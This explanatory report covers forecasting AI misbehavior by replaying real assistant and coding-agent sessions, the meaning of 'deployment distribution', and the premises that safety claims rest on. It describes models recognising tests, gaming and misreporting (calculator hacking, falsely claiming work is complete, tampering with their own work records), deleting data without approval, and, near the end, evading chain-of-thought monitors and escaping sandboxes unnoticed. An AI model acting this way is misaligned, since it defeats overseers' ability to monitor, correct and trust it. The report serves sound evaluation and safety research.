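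The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. If the simulation had been perfect, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI sees this as good news, because engineers can make a simulation more faithful but can't stop users from changing. Williams and colleagues mainly suspected a mismatch in the software that generated the responses, and they have since fixed that mismatch.

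The small effect of different conversations is also encouraging, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would be as robust for a new model with quite different capabilities. They also found that misbehavior rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation, but it still suggests that a developer should take prefixes from the most recent weeks, not from longer periods like those used in the study.

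### Whether the model could tell

The GPT-5.2 detector that recognized nearly every conventional test labeled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It labeled simulated conversations as tests at almost the same rate, 5.1%, according to OpenAI.

Williams and colleagues also looked for signs of test awareness in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests. Metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of samples from the conventional tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

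This removes most of the overlap problem that makes conventional tests hard to reweight. Simulated and real conversations may still be distinguishable, because the detector had to choose between "test" and "real use", and a replayed conversation is partly both. A detector trained to spot replays might do better. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this comparison. In a real forecast, the new model reads earlier responses that another model wrote, which could be a cue that the conversation is a replay.

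### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a chat is relatively simple because the model mostly needs the text. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools, and their results depend on files, servers and other people's work at the time. A developer can't restore all of this, and it would be reckless to let an untested model act on live systems to see whether it does damage.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, make up the tool results. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent, and had GPT-5.5 take over the last turn. The model that simulated the tools could draw on four kinds of information:

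- the original session, so that an identical command could return the identical result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

In the realism test, another copy of GPT-5.4 saw the real and simulated versions of the last turn side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions in this setup, its misbehavior rates were close to those in the real sessions.

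The result shows that realistic tool simulation is possible, at least when the new agent behaves somewhat like the old one. If the new agent acts very differently, the original session helps less and the simulator has to invent more. The 49.5% figure also comes from only one judge, which was the same model as the simulator. A more capable agent that can run its own checks might notice inconsistencies that this judge missed.

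### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators usually can't see a company's private conversations. Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could be used instead. It is a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three GPT-5-series models each rewrote the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less often, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

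Replaying conversations predicts a new model's behavior surprisingly well, even though the conversations are two or three years out of date. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the rates in real use. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a similar rate in replayed WildChat conversations and in real use, although WildChat is older than the behavior.

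The method was much less accurate for six kinds of misbehavior linked to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was complete. Its errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. WildChat contains little agent work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

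They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four laboratories, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response was misaligned in any way. Anthropic's Petri audits had covered 11 of these models, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehavior, while most WildChat conversations are mundane. Perhaps models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Or perhaps Petri's overall scores also mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behavior. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right, and they acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

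### What the forecasts leave out

The accuracy figures cover only part of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and any use of the models through other companies' software. People who choose a temporary chat may well be discussing something sensitive, so the missing conversations could differ in ways that matter for safety.

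A forecast can also match the later measurement when both are wrong, because they rely on the same graders. If the graders miss half of all lies each time, the two figures will still agree. A successful forecast therefore shows that the simulation reproduces what the graders would find in real use, but not that the graders are right. This matters most for deception, where graders often depend on the model revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

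The simulation also stops after one response. Suppose the company's new assistant becomes a little more flattering with every turn. In a replay, the first 39 turns come from the old assistant, so the new one never builds the conversation that would bring out its worst behavior. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. But longer simulations need realistic user replies, which are hard to produce. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) measures how closely simulated users of coding agents match the real people in recorded sessions. In one of its tests, a simulated user writes three replies in a row, each building on its own earlier ones.

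A random sample of conversations will also probably miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and continues to use adversarial tests for severe risks. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method called LURE that combines the two approaches by replaying a real agent session and adding a test prompt at the end. This puts a rare temptation in a realistic setting, but the results no longer show how often such a temptation arises.

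Old conversations also can't show what people will do with new features. If the company gives its assistant the power to make purchases, its records will contain few conversations in which an assistant could misuse that power, so the forecast may be accurate for familiar uses but useless for purchases.

### Later releases

OpenAI now reports deployment simulations in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. For the next release, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would tend to cancel. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast about as much disallowed content overall from GPT-5.6 Sol as from GPT-5.5. The main exception was sexual content, which was forecast to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The simulation showed no calculator hacking.

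The same system card reports how well GPT-5.5's simulated responses matched its real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior, and several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Forecasts are valuable because they can be tested, so a developer who keeps improving the method also has to preserve the old version.

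One later forecast received some confirmation. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' actual use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from a late version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself, so the forecast wasn't based only on an older model's use.

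To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference too large to be chance. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. The gap from the original sessions may reflect the different models rather than an unrealistic simulation, and OpenAI found almost identical rates of metagaming in the simulation and in real use. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Stated awareness of testing is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this result can't rule out unstated awareness.

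OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites this simulation as evidence that Astra is better aligned. It also says that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. The graders rely on that reasoning, so flags could have dropped partly because Astra's misbehavior is harder to see. This is a bigger concern for deception than for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could usually catch those from the actions alone.

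## Which notion of "deployment distribution" would make the inference sound?

The replay forecasts came close partly because people brought similar conversations to each new ChatGPT model. A developer who counts on this similarity assumes that D_dep already exists before release, an assumption Mukundan and colleagues say shouldn't be taken for granted. Anyone can write down a probability measure over everything an open-ended assistant might receive, but this gives no reason to think future interactions will follow it. A user's next message depends on the user's choices, the model's answers, the interface and the surrounding workflow, and past conversations alone can't identify the process that produces it. Without a justified link between the evaluation data and future use, they argue, a benchmark average can't serve as a guarantee.

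A developer can meet this objection by explaining which population or process the test represents, and why it is the right one for the intended use. "Deployment distribution" could mean at least five things here, and they differ in what a tester can do with them:

| Meaning of D_dep | Can testers sample it before release? | Does it stay fixed after release? | Does it cover rare and hostile inputs? | Does it look the same to the model in tests and use? |
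|---|---|---|---|---|
| A snapshot of past traffic | Yes | No | Only as often as they occurred | Nearly, for replayed chats |
| An operational profile within a bounded domain | Yes | The boundary can, the mix may not | Rare ones if someone lists them | Depends on how testers produce the inputs |
| An interaction process | Only by simulation or a limited release | Not reliably | Only as far as users' reactions are known | Only if the simulation is convincing |
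| A set of distributions | Yes, one kind of input at a time | Yes, while use stays within the set | Rare kinds, but not the worst input of each kind | Not for inputs that occur only in real use |
| An adversary or arbitrary sequence | No | Nothing has to stay fixed | Yes | Irrelevant if the guarantee holds for every input |

One example can run through all five. Suppose the company's new assistant answers questions in chat and also carries out tasks as an agent (agentic work). It misbehaves in 0.01% of chats and 1% of agentic tasks. If a is the agentic share of conversations, the overall misbehavior rate is

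0.01% × (1 − a) + 1% × a

The model stays the same throughout, and only a changes.

### A snapshot of past traffic

In last month's records, 99 of every 100 conversations were chats. The formula gives a failure rate of 0.02%, or about 2,000 failures a day at ten million conversations a day. Half of these failures come from the 1% of conversations that are agentic.

A snapshot of last month's conversations is easy to sample because the company already has the data, but the mix can change afterward. If agentic work grows to 20% of conversations, the failure rate rises from 0.02% to 0.21%, or about 21,000 failures a day. The 0.02% estimate was correct for last month, and a larger sample from that month would have made it more precise but would not have helped predict the increase.

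Random sampling from a snapshot also yields little evidence about uses that are still uncommon. Among 10,000 sampled conversations, about 100 would be agentic, and an assistant that fails in 1% of such tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 of them without failing. Missing those failures changes the estimate for last month by only 0.01 percentage points. But if agentic tasks grew to 20% of conversations, the same failures would make up nearly all of the misbehavior.

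### An operational profile and a bounded domain

Software engineers have long tried to describe future use directly. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined the operational profile as a quantitative description of how a system will be used. Engineers list the system's operations, estimate how often people will use each one, and test in proportion. If testing ends early because of the schedule, the most-used operations will still have received the most testing.

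Testing in proportion to use makes sense when the goal is a low average failure rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. So the number of faults that testers find is a poor guide to reliability. But rare faults matter more when many people share one system. If ten million people each used a program enough to trigger such a fault once in 5,000 years, it would cause about 2,000 failures a year.

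Zhao's main point is that a profile describes particular users. Someone who only chats with the company's assistant sees misbehavior in 0.01% of conversations, and a programmer who only gives it tasks sees misbehavior in 1%. The overall figure of 0.02% may not describe either of them. Real models can also perform very differently across tasks. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o scored about 91% on one set of reading questions and 55% on another. A user who asked 90% easier questions and 10% harder ones would get right answers 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would get them 59% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly, so its reliability depended much less on the mix.

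Requests in the same category of a profile can also differ in wording and format. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and others in which changing only the format of a prompt shifted one Llama model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A developer therefore has to know how people phrase each kind of request, as well as how often they make it. Even if the test prompts match the profile, the model may recognize them as tests.

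Vehicle engineers add a boundary called the operational design domain, which *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines as the set of conditions under which a system is meant to function safely. For a self-driving car, it might include motorways in dry weather and exclude snow. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general, and criticizes most audits of algorithms for examining a system's general properties without considering where it will operate.

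A domain defines which conditions count, while a profile gives the probability of each. A developer needs the probabilities to calculate an average rate, but the domain has the advantage that the developer can enforce its boundary. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) treats the domain as an enforceable boundary for language-model agents. Running outside the domain voids every guarantee that depends on it, so the system cuts any plan back to the permitted part. The boundary can reflect rules as well as abilities. For example, a hospital robot might be able to get down a crowded corridor but not be allowed to use it at certain hours.

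The company can't enforce the mix so easily, since it can't dictate how many people use the agentic tools it offers. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* addresses this problem for conventional software, where new services or changes in users' behavior can undermine an earlier certification. In the mixed-traffic example, the company can simply keep the two measured rates, 0.01% and 1%, and put the new agentic share into the formula. This works only if the rates within chat and within agentic work have stayed the same. If people start giving the assistant harder or riskier tasks, the 1% is out of date as well.

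### An interaction process

Both a snapshot and a profile treat inputs as something that happens to the model. In a conversation, however, most inputs are partly the model's own doing. Let u be the rule by which users choose their next message and m the rule by which the model responds. The probability of a whole conversation is then a product over its turns:

P(conversation) = Π u(xₜ | everything so far) · m(yₜ | everything so far, xₜ)

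The company has m because it built the model. It still needs u, but it only has records of how people reacted to what an older model wrote. If the new model writes something the old one never did, the company has no data on what users do next.

A simple version of this approach treats use as a set of states with a probability for each move between them. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) describes such usage models, a type of Markov chain, as a basis for testing software. Suppose a conversation lasts ten turns and starts as a chat. With the old assistant, users turned it into an agentic task with a probability of 0.1% per turn, so about 1% of conversations became agentic. The new assistant often ends its answers by offering to do the job itself, which raises the probability to 2.2% per turn. About 20% of conversations then become agentic, and the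 overall misbehavior rate goes from 0.02% to 0.21%. It rises because the assistant's offers changed the mix of strata (here, chat and agentic work), even though the rate within each stratum is still what the company measured.

Release can also change who uses a system and what they want from it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general framework for such effects. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. In their framework, releasing a model θ produces a distribution D(θ), and a different model would produce a different one. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the distribution that its own release brings about:

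PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z comes from D(θ)

Perdomo and colleagues wrote the definition for predictive models, but it also works for a chat assistant if θ includes the assistant's tools, price and interface as well as its weights. If θ included only the weights, adding a purchase button would change how people use the assistant without changing θ.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split this risk into two parts. If φ is the model already in use, then

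PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's risk on current traffic, which replayed conversations estimate. The bracket is the change in risk that release causes. In the example, the first term is 0.02% and the bracket is about 0.19%, so a perfect replay would measure less than a tenth of the eventual risk.

The bracket can't be large if use responds only weakly to a change of model. Perdomo and colleagues express this as ε-sensitivity, which requires the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) to be at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. If ε = 0, release doesn't change the distribution. They compare distributions using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The condition is natural for a small scoring formula but much less useful for a language model,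 where a small change to the weights might remove the assistant's tendency to avoid tools. Perdomo and colleagues also generally assume that the decision maker doesn't know D, and that releasing the same model at two different times gives the same distribution. An assistant whose users are still discovering what it can do doesn't meet the second assumption.

Even a forecast that people react to can come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that at least one public forecast will be correct if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. Suppose the company publishes its expected misbehavior rate, and people give the assistant less agentic work when that rate is higher. The agentic share would be 30% at a published rate of zero, and it falls by 5 percentage points for every 0.1 percentage points added to that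 rate. If the company publishes 0.02%, the agentic share is 29% and the actual misbehavior rate is 0.30%. If it publishes 0.205%, the share is just below 20% and the actual rate matches the published one.

To find that figure, the company would have to know how people respond, and even an accurate forecast isn't necessarily a good one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a predictor meets a demanding standard of accuracy about the outcomes it influences, yet has the highest possible performative risk.

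If the company measures again and retrains after each release, the results may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if ε is small enough, but only for strongly convex losses, which have a single well-defined minimum. Language models don't have such losses. In one of the paper's toy examples, the outcome always moves to the opposite of what the model predicted, and retraining switches back and forth forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a settled model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. If people who lost files to the assistant stop giving it tasks, the agentic share could fall back to 1% and the measured rate to 0.02%, even though the assistant is no safer than before.

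An interaction process is probably the most accurate description of real use, but it is also the hardest to test. Simulated users have to react as real people would. A limited release shows real reactions, but only from a few people, and it won't show what happens once the assistant is well known and attracts attackers.

### A set of distributions

If the company can't say what the mix will be, it may still be able to say what it won't be. It can define a set U of plausible distributions and look for a guarantee that holds for the worst one:

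worst-case risk = max R(D), over all D in U

Distributionally robust optimization means training or choosing a model to make this worst case as good as possible. For a finished model, the developer only has to calculate the worst case. Zhao suggests using sets or intervals of plausible profiles when nobody can defend precise frequencies.

With chat and agentic work, the calculation is easy because the rate rises steadily with a. If agentic work makes up at most 30% of conversations, the rate can't exceed 0.31%. If the company allows any mix at all, the limit is the rate in the worst stratum, 1%. Other ways of defining the set give very different limits:

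| What the company assumes about future use | Worst-case misbehavior rate |
|---|---|
| At most 30% of conversations are agentic | 0.31% |
| No kind of input becomes more than 30 times as common as in the snapshot | 0.60% |
| Any mix of the two strata | 1% |
| The total variation distance from the snapshot is at most 0.29 | 29% |

All four assumptions allow the agentic share to rise from 1% to 30%. The limit of 0.60% comes from importance weighting. If no weight exceeds 30, the weighted average loss can't exceed 30 times the original average of 0.02%. The total variation limit is so high because it allows for all of the new traffic failing. The limit falls by a factor of almost 100 if we know that the new traffic will be agentic work and have measured the failure rate there.

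The company also has to test differently to set a worst-case limit. It could estimate the 0.02% by sampling at random, but the limit depends mostly on the failure rate on agentic tasks, so it should test far more of those than the snapshot contains. In 5,000 agentic tests, it would expect about 50 failures, compared with about one in 5,000 randomly sampled tests.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, worked through a small real case in which three language models read a chemical's official web page and voted on which hazard warnings apply. The system was more reliable for chemicals with a single warning, which they assumed would make up 20% of use. On that assumption, they put the failure rate between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they let the share vary from 5% to 35%, the range widened to 2.9% to 6.7%. Not knowing the mix therefore added comparatively little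 to the uncertainty, most of which came from limited evidence about the models. But they tested only nine chemicals and sorted them by the official record. A deployed system would not have that record in advance, so to estimate the mix from a usage log, the developer would need to sort chemicals by some feature of the input.

Such a log can supply a set, but probably not the one the company needs. With M logged conversations, of which m are agentic, the method that Tunctürk and colleagues describe puts the expected share between

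m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s determines how much weight prior ignorance gets. With 100 agentic conversations out of 10,000 and s = 2, the interval runs from 1.00% to 1.02%. This is a good estimate of the share when the company kept the log, but it doesn't allow for growth. A limit of 30% has to come from somewhere else, such as a cap on how many agentic tasks the system accepts.

Mukundan and colleagues sensibly suggest using such ranges to ask whether the same action is justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If the company would release the assistant at a rate of 0.31%, it doesn't need to know whether the true rate will be 0.02% or 0.21%. But if it would release at 0.02% and not at 0.21%, the decision depends on a mix it can't predict.

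A set of mixes covers changes in the proportions of the strata but not changes within them. It also doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves only when it classifies a situation as real with high confidence. The company could add "conversations that are clearly real" as a third stratum, but it would have no test results for that stratum.

### No distribution at all

Attackers adapt their inputs to the model's responses rather than drawing them at random. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such attacks as a form of performative prediction, since the attacker is reacting to the deployed model. Zhao concludes that an attacker's inputs need not follow any operational profile, and that security claims need separate worst-case or game-theoretic reasoning.

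The example shows why an average is not enough. A 1% failure rate in agentic work could mean that every task has a 1% chance of going wrong, or that one task in 100 goes wrong every time and the others never do. Both would give the same average score on random agentic tasks. In the first case, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. In the second, once an attacker finds a task that goes wrong, the attack always works, and anyone else can copy it.

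The strictest approach drops even the assumption of an attacker and allows any sequence of inputs. The relevant quantity is then the highest failure probability over all permitted inputs. In the example, this could be from 1% to 100%, and neither the averages nor further clean tests can narrow that range.

In practice, a guarantee for every input usually comes from limits outside the model rather than from its behavior. An agent without the credentials to delete a database can't delete it, whatever it reads or however it interprets its situation. Some methods also bound the long-run error rate for any sequence of inputs by correcting the system after each observed failure, but this works only after release.

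### Bounded workflows and scenarios

Mukundan and colleagues still accept that a bounded workflow may justify a distribution. In other cases, they favor testing scenarios and analyzing plausible environments, which support narrower claims. They also want regulators to require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, and evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries.

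Zhao's main example is a workflow of this kind. A customer-support assistant reads a restricted account summary and the company's policies, answers billing questions and recommends when to involve a person, but can't change anyone's account. The company would accept a version only if the 95% upper limit on serious failures per billing conversation were below 2.5%. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, revealing private account details and falsely reporting that a problem is solved. In Zhao's invented result, the estimated rate is 1.8% but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support acceptance. Someone could check every part of the claim, including whether conversations after release are still about billing.

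Narrowing the scope helps the mixed-traffic assistant in the same way. Without restrictions, its misbehavior rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, depending on what people do with it. If the company releases only the chat function, the rate is 0.01%, and no assumption about the agentic share is needed. If a loophole still lets users turn 0.5% of conversations into agentic tasks, the rate is about 0.015%. If the company releases both functions but stops accepting agentic tasks once they reach 30% of conversations, the limit of 0.31% no longer depends on a forecast. Each restriction replaces an assumption about users with something the company controls. However, the restrictions make the product less useful, and the company still has to establish the rates within the permitted uses.

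For assistants that can't be restricted in this way, there is a good case for using scenarios. Suppose the company reports that its assistant asked for confirmation in all 300 trials in which an ambiguous instruction could have led it to delete production data. The company can report this without estimating how often such instructions occur, and a customer with production data learns more from it than from an overall rate of 0.02%. An overall rate can also seem more certain than it is, because it hides the assumption about the mix.

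But testing by scenario still relies on probabilities. The confirmation test estimates a failure rate within its scenario, with an upper limit of about 1%, and assumes that the trials resemble real cases of that kind. The company avoids assigning weights to the scenarios, but it needs some weights to choose between assistants with different strengths or to decide which of a thousand possible scenarios to test first. And if testers leave a scenario off the list, the results won't reveal the omission.

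The success of replay is also a reason not to abandon probabilities for all open-ended use. ChatGPT's use is open-ended, yet Williams and colleagues' forecasts of its misbehavior rates were usually fairly close. Zhao would judge a profile by whether it helps to predict what happens in later operation. Mukundan and colleagues are right that a probability measure needs justification, but a record of successful forecasts can provide some of it. So far, that record covers short periods and common misbehavior, but not the year in which a chat product becomes an agent.

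### Which notion suits which claim

For a claim about the average misbehavior rate over the next few weeks, a recent snapshot is usually the best choice, because the mix has little time to change. For a year ahead, the company should report the rate in each stratum together with a range for the mix. "Between 0.02% and 0.31%, if agentic work stays between 1% and 30%" is much more likely to be true than "0.02%". Customers who know their own mix can also use the stratum rates to calculate their own rate.

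Comparing two models sometimes requires no deployment distribution. If an update lowers the misbehavior rate in both chat and agentic work, it lowers the overall rate for every mix of the two. If the update lowers the chat rate from 0.01% to 0.005% but raises the agentic rate from 1% to 1.2%, the overall rate falls only if agentic work makes up less than about 2.4% of conversations. The update would therefore look better in a snapshot with 1% agentic work, but a few months of growth in agentic work could reverse the result.

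The interaction process can also change when a model is updated. Suppose an updated model misbehaves in only 0.008% of chats and 0.9% of agentic tasks, both lower than the old model's rates, but is so much more useful that agentic work rises from 1% to 20% of conversations. The overall misbehavior rate then rises more than ninefold, from 0.02% to 0.19%, even though the new model is safer on any given task. A developer therefore has to say whether it is comparing the two models or the consequences of releasing them.

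None of the distributions supports a claim that a catastrophe will never happen, because even a worst-case limit over a large set of distributions limits only an average. Such a claim has to hold for every input, including those from attackers or unforeseen situations, so the developer has to argue from what the system is able to do. For the company's assistant, the most convincing claim of this kind would be narrow, for example that it can't delete a customer's production data because it never has access to that data.

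## What must be added to test results before they support a safety claim?

Most useful assistants have access to something they could damage, so a claim that they are safe depends partly on how they behave. Good test results support such a claim only if the developer also has a reason to expect the same behavior in use. The developer might know which differences between test and use affect the model, or what happens inside the model when it misbehaves. It might be able to correct mistakes after release before they do much harm, or have a long record of successful forecasts. Safety cases rely on such premises, usually several.

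### Which differences must be harmless

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability for determining when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another. The researcher starts with a causal diagram, where an arrow from A to B means that A directly affects B, then adds a marker pointing to each variable that may be produced differently in the two populations. The marked diagram is called a selection diagram. A researcher who leaves a variable unmarked assumes that it responds to its causes in the same way in both populations.

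In their standard example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment, and officials in New York, where people are older on average, want to know what to expect. If age changes the effect, they should average the effects at each age, weighted by New York's mix of ages. Now suppose the trial recorded language skills instead of age, and the cities have the same mix of ages but differ in language skills, which don't change the effect. The Los Angeles result then applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting it by language skills would introduce an error. In both cases the cities differ in a recorded trait that is correlated with the effect, so officials can tell whether to reweight only from the arrows in the causal diagram.

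A simple diagram for the company's assistant might have these arrows:

- task → response
- cues → impression → response
- response → harm

The task is what the user wants done, and the cues are everything else in the context. The impression is whether the model takes the situation for a test. Each difference between test and use then puts a marker somewhere in the diagram:

| Difference | Marker points to | When it does no damage to the inference |
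|---|---|---|
| Users bring a different mix of tasks | Task | The company has tested each task and knows the mix in use |
| Tests have a different format or less detail | Cues | No chain of arrows leads from the cues to the response |
| Actions have real consequences | Harm | The grader scores what each action would have done in use |

The cues are the hard case. Suppose the assistant misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes for real and never in the others. If it takes 99% of tests for tests, its misbehavior rate in the test is 0.01%. If it takes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is 0.95%, or 95 times as high. A company that could measure the impression could calculate the second figure from the first, using

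R_dep = Σ p_dep(t, b) · L(t, b)

where t is the task and b the impression. It would need many more tests, though, because only about 100 out of 10,000 would have left the assistant with the impression that matters.

Nobody can yet draw this diagram for a language model with any confidence. A medical researcher can often justify leaving out an arrow from background knowledge, such as the fact that a patient's street address doesn't change how a drug binds to a cell. Developers have no comparable knowledge about their models. They know every arithmetic operation in the network, but a diagram of those operations has billions of nodes, and none is labeled as representing the model's impression that it is being tested. Some arrows are also unexpected, such as the one from a prompt's format to a model's accuracy. And the same change can have opposite effects in different models, as steering away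 from test awareness did in QwQ and Qwen3. So a diagram established for one model may be wrong for the next.

Developers can send the same request twice and change only one cue, which gives them a big advantage over medical researchers, who can't change a patient's age. If the grader gives matching verdicts on all of 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, then with 95% confidence the cue changes the verdict for no more than about 3 in 10,000 requests of that kind. In practice, this lets testers rule out influences one at a time, but only for cues that someone has thought to vary.

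### Knowing what produces the misbehavior

A developer wouldn't need a complete list of cues if it knew that a kind of misbehavior always depended on a few features inside the model. A prompt could then cause the misbehavior only by changing those features, so the tests would only have to cover the values the features can take. The argument is the same as for working with a summary of the input, except that here the developer reads the summary from the model's activations.

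Suppose harmful advice depends on a single internal feature, and the company has tested the assistant thoroughly at values from 0 to 8. After release, the company can measure this feature in every conversation without grading any responses. If 0.1% of conversations go above 8, it can stop those 10,000 a day for review, and the test results cover the rest. The company would notice even a kind of input no tester had imagined if its value fell outside the tested range.

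Anthropic's suppression experiments suggest that certain features influence Claude's misbehavior, but it is much harder to show that nothing else contributes to it. Tools for reading activations also miss things, as Donnelly and colleagues found with their section-sign model. Developers can now use interpretability to find problems by showing that a feature raises the misbehavior rate, but they can't yet use it to support the claim that tests need to cover only that feature.

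A model's written reasoning is another way to see the mechanism, and reading it requires no special tools. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called it an opportunity for AI safety, because a monitor can search the reasoning for an intention to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. The safety argument is that some harmful plans are too complicated for a model to carry out without writing down the steps. If so, the company doesn't have to find the situation that triggers such a plan before release, since a monitor can catch the plan whenever it appears. The argument holds only if the model can't do the planning silently and can't disguise what it writes.

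OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026), published in March, reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning, which the company considered reassuring. By December the outlook was worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its tests before release, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than it had expected.

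*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes how the institute measured silent reasoning by having models solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only those that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although this was still difficult to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

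The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The model was tested with its safeguards turned off. The test measured ability rather than propensity, and ability is what matters for this premise because the company wants to know whether a monitor would notice misbehavior if it occurred.

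A monitor's performance may also change between testing and use. In 96% of runs in one test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A monitor that catches 95% of planted misbehavior in a trial may therefore do better or worse in use, where the model may have different beliefs about who is reading.

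Monitoring is still useful. When some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their own work, their reasoning revealed it, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that a model had successfully falsified its reasoning. But AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect the decline to continue. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI's measures are imperfect, but it concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It also calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases. A company that relies on readable reasoning should therefore measure monitorability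 again for every new model.

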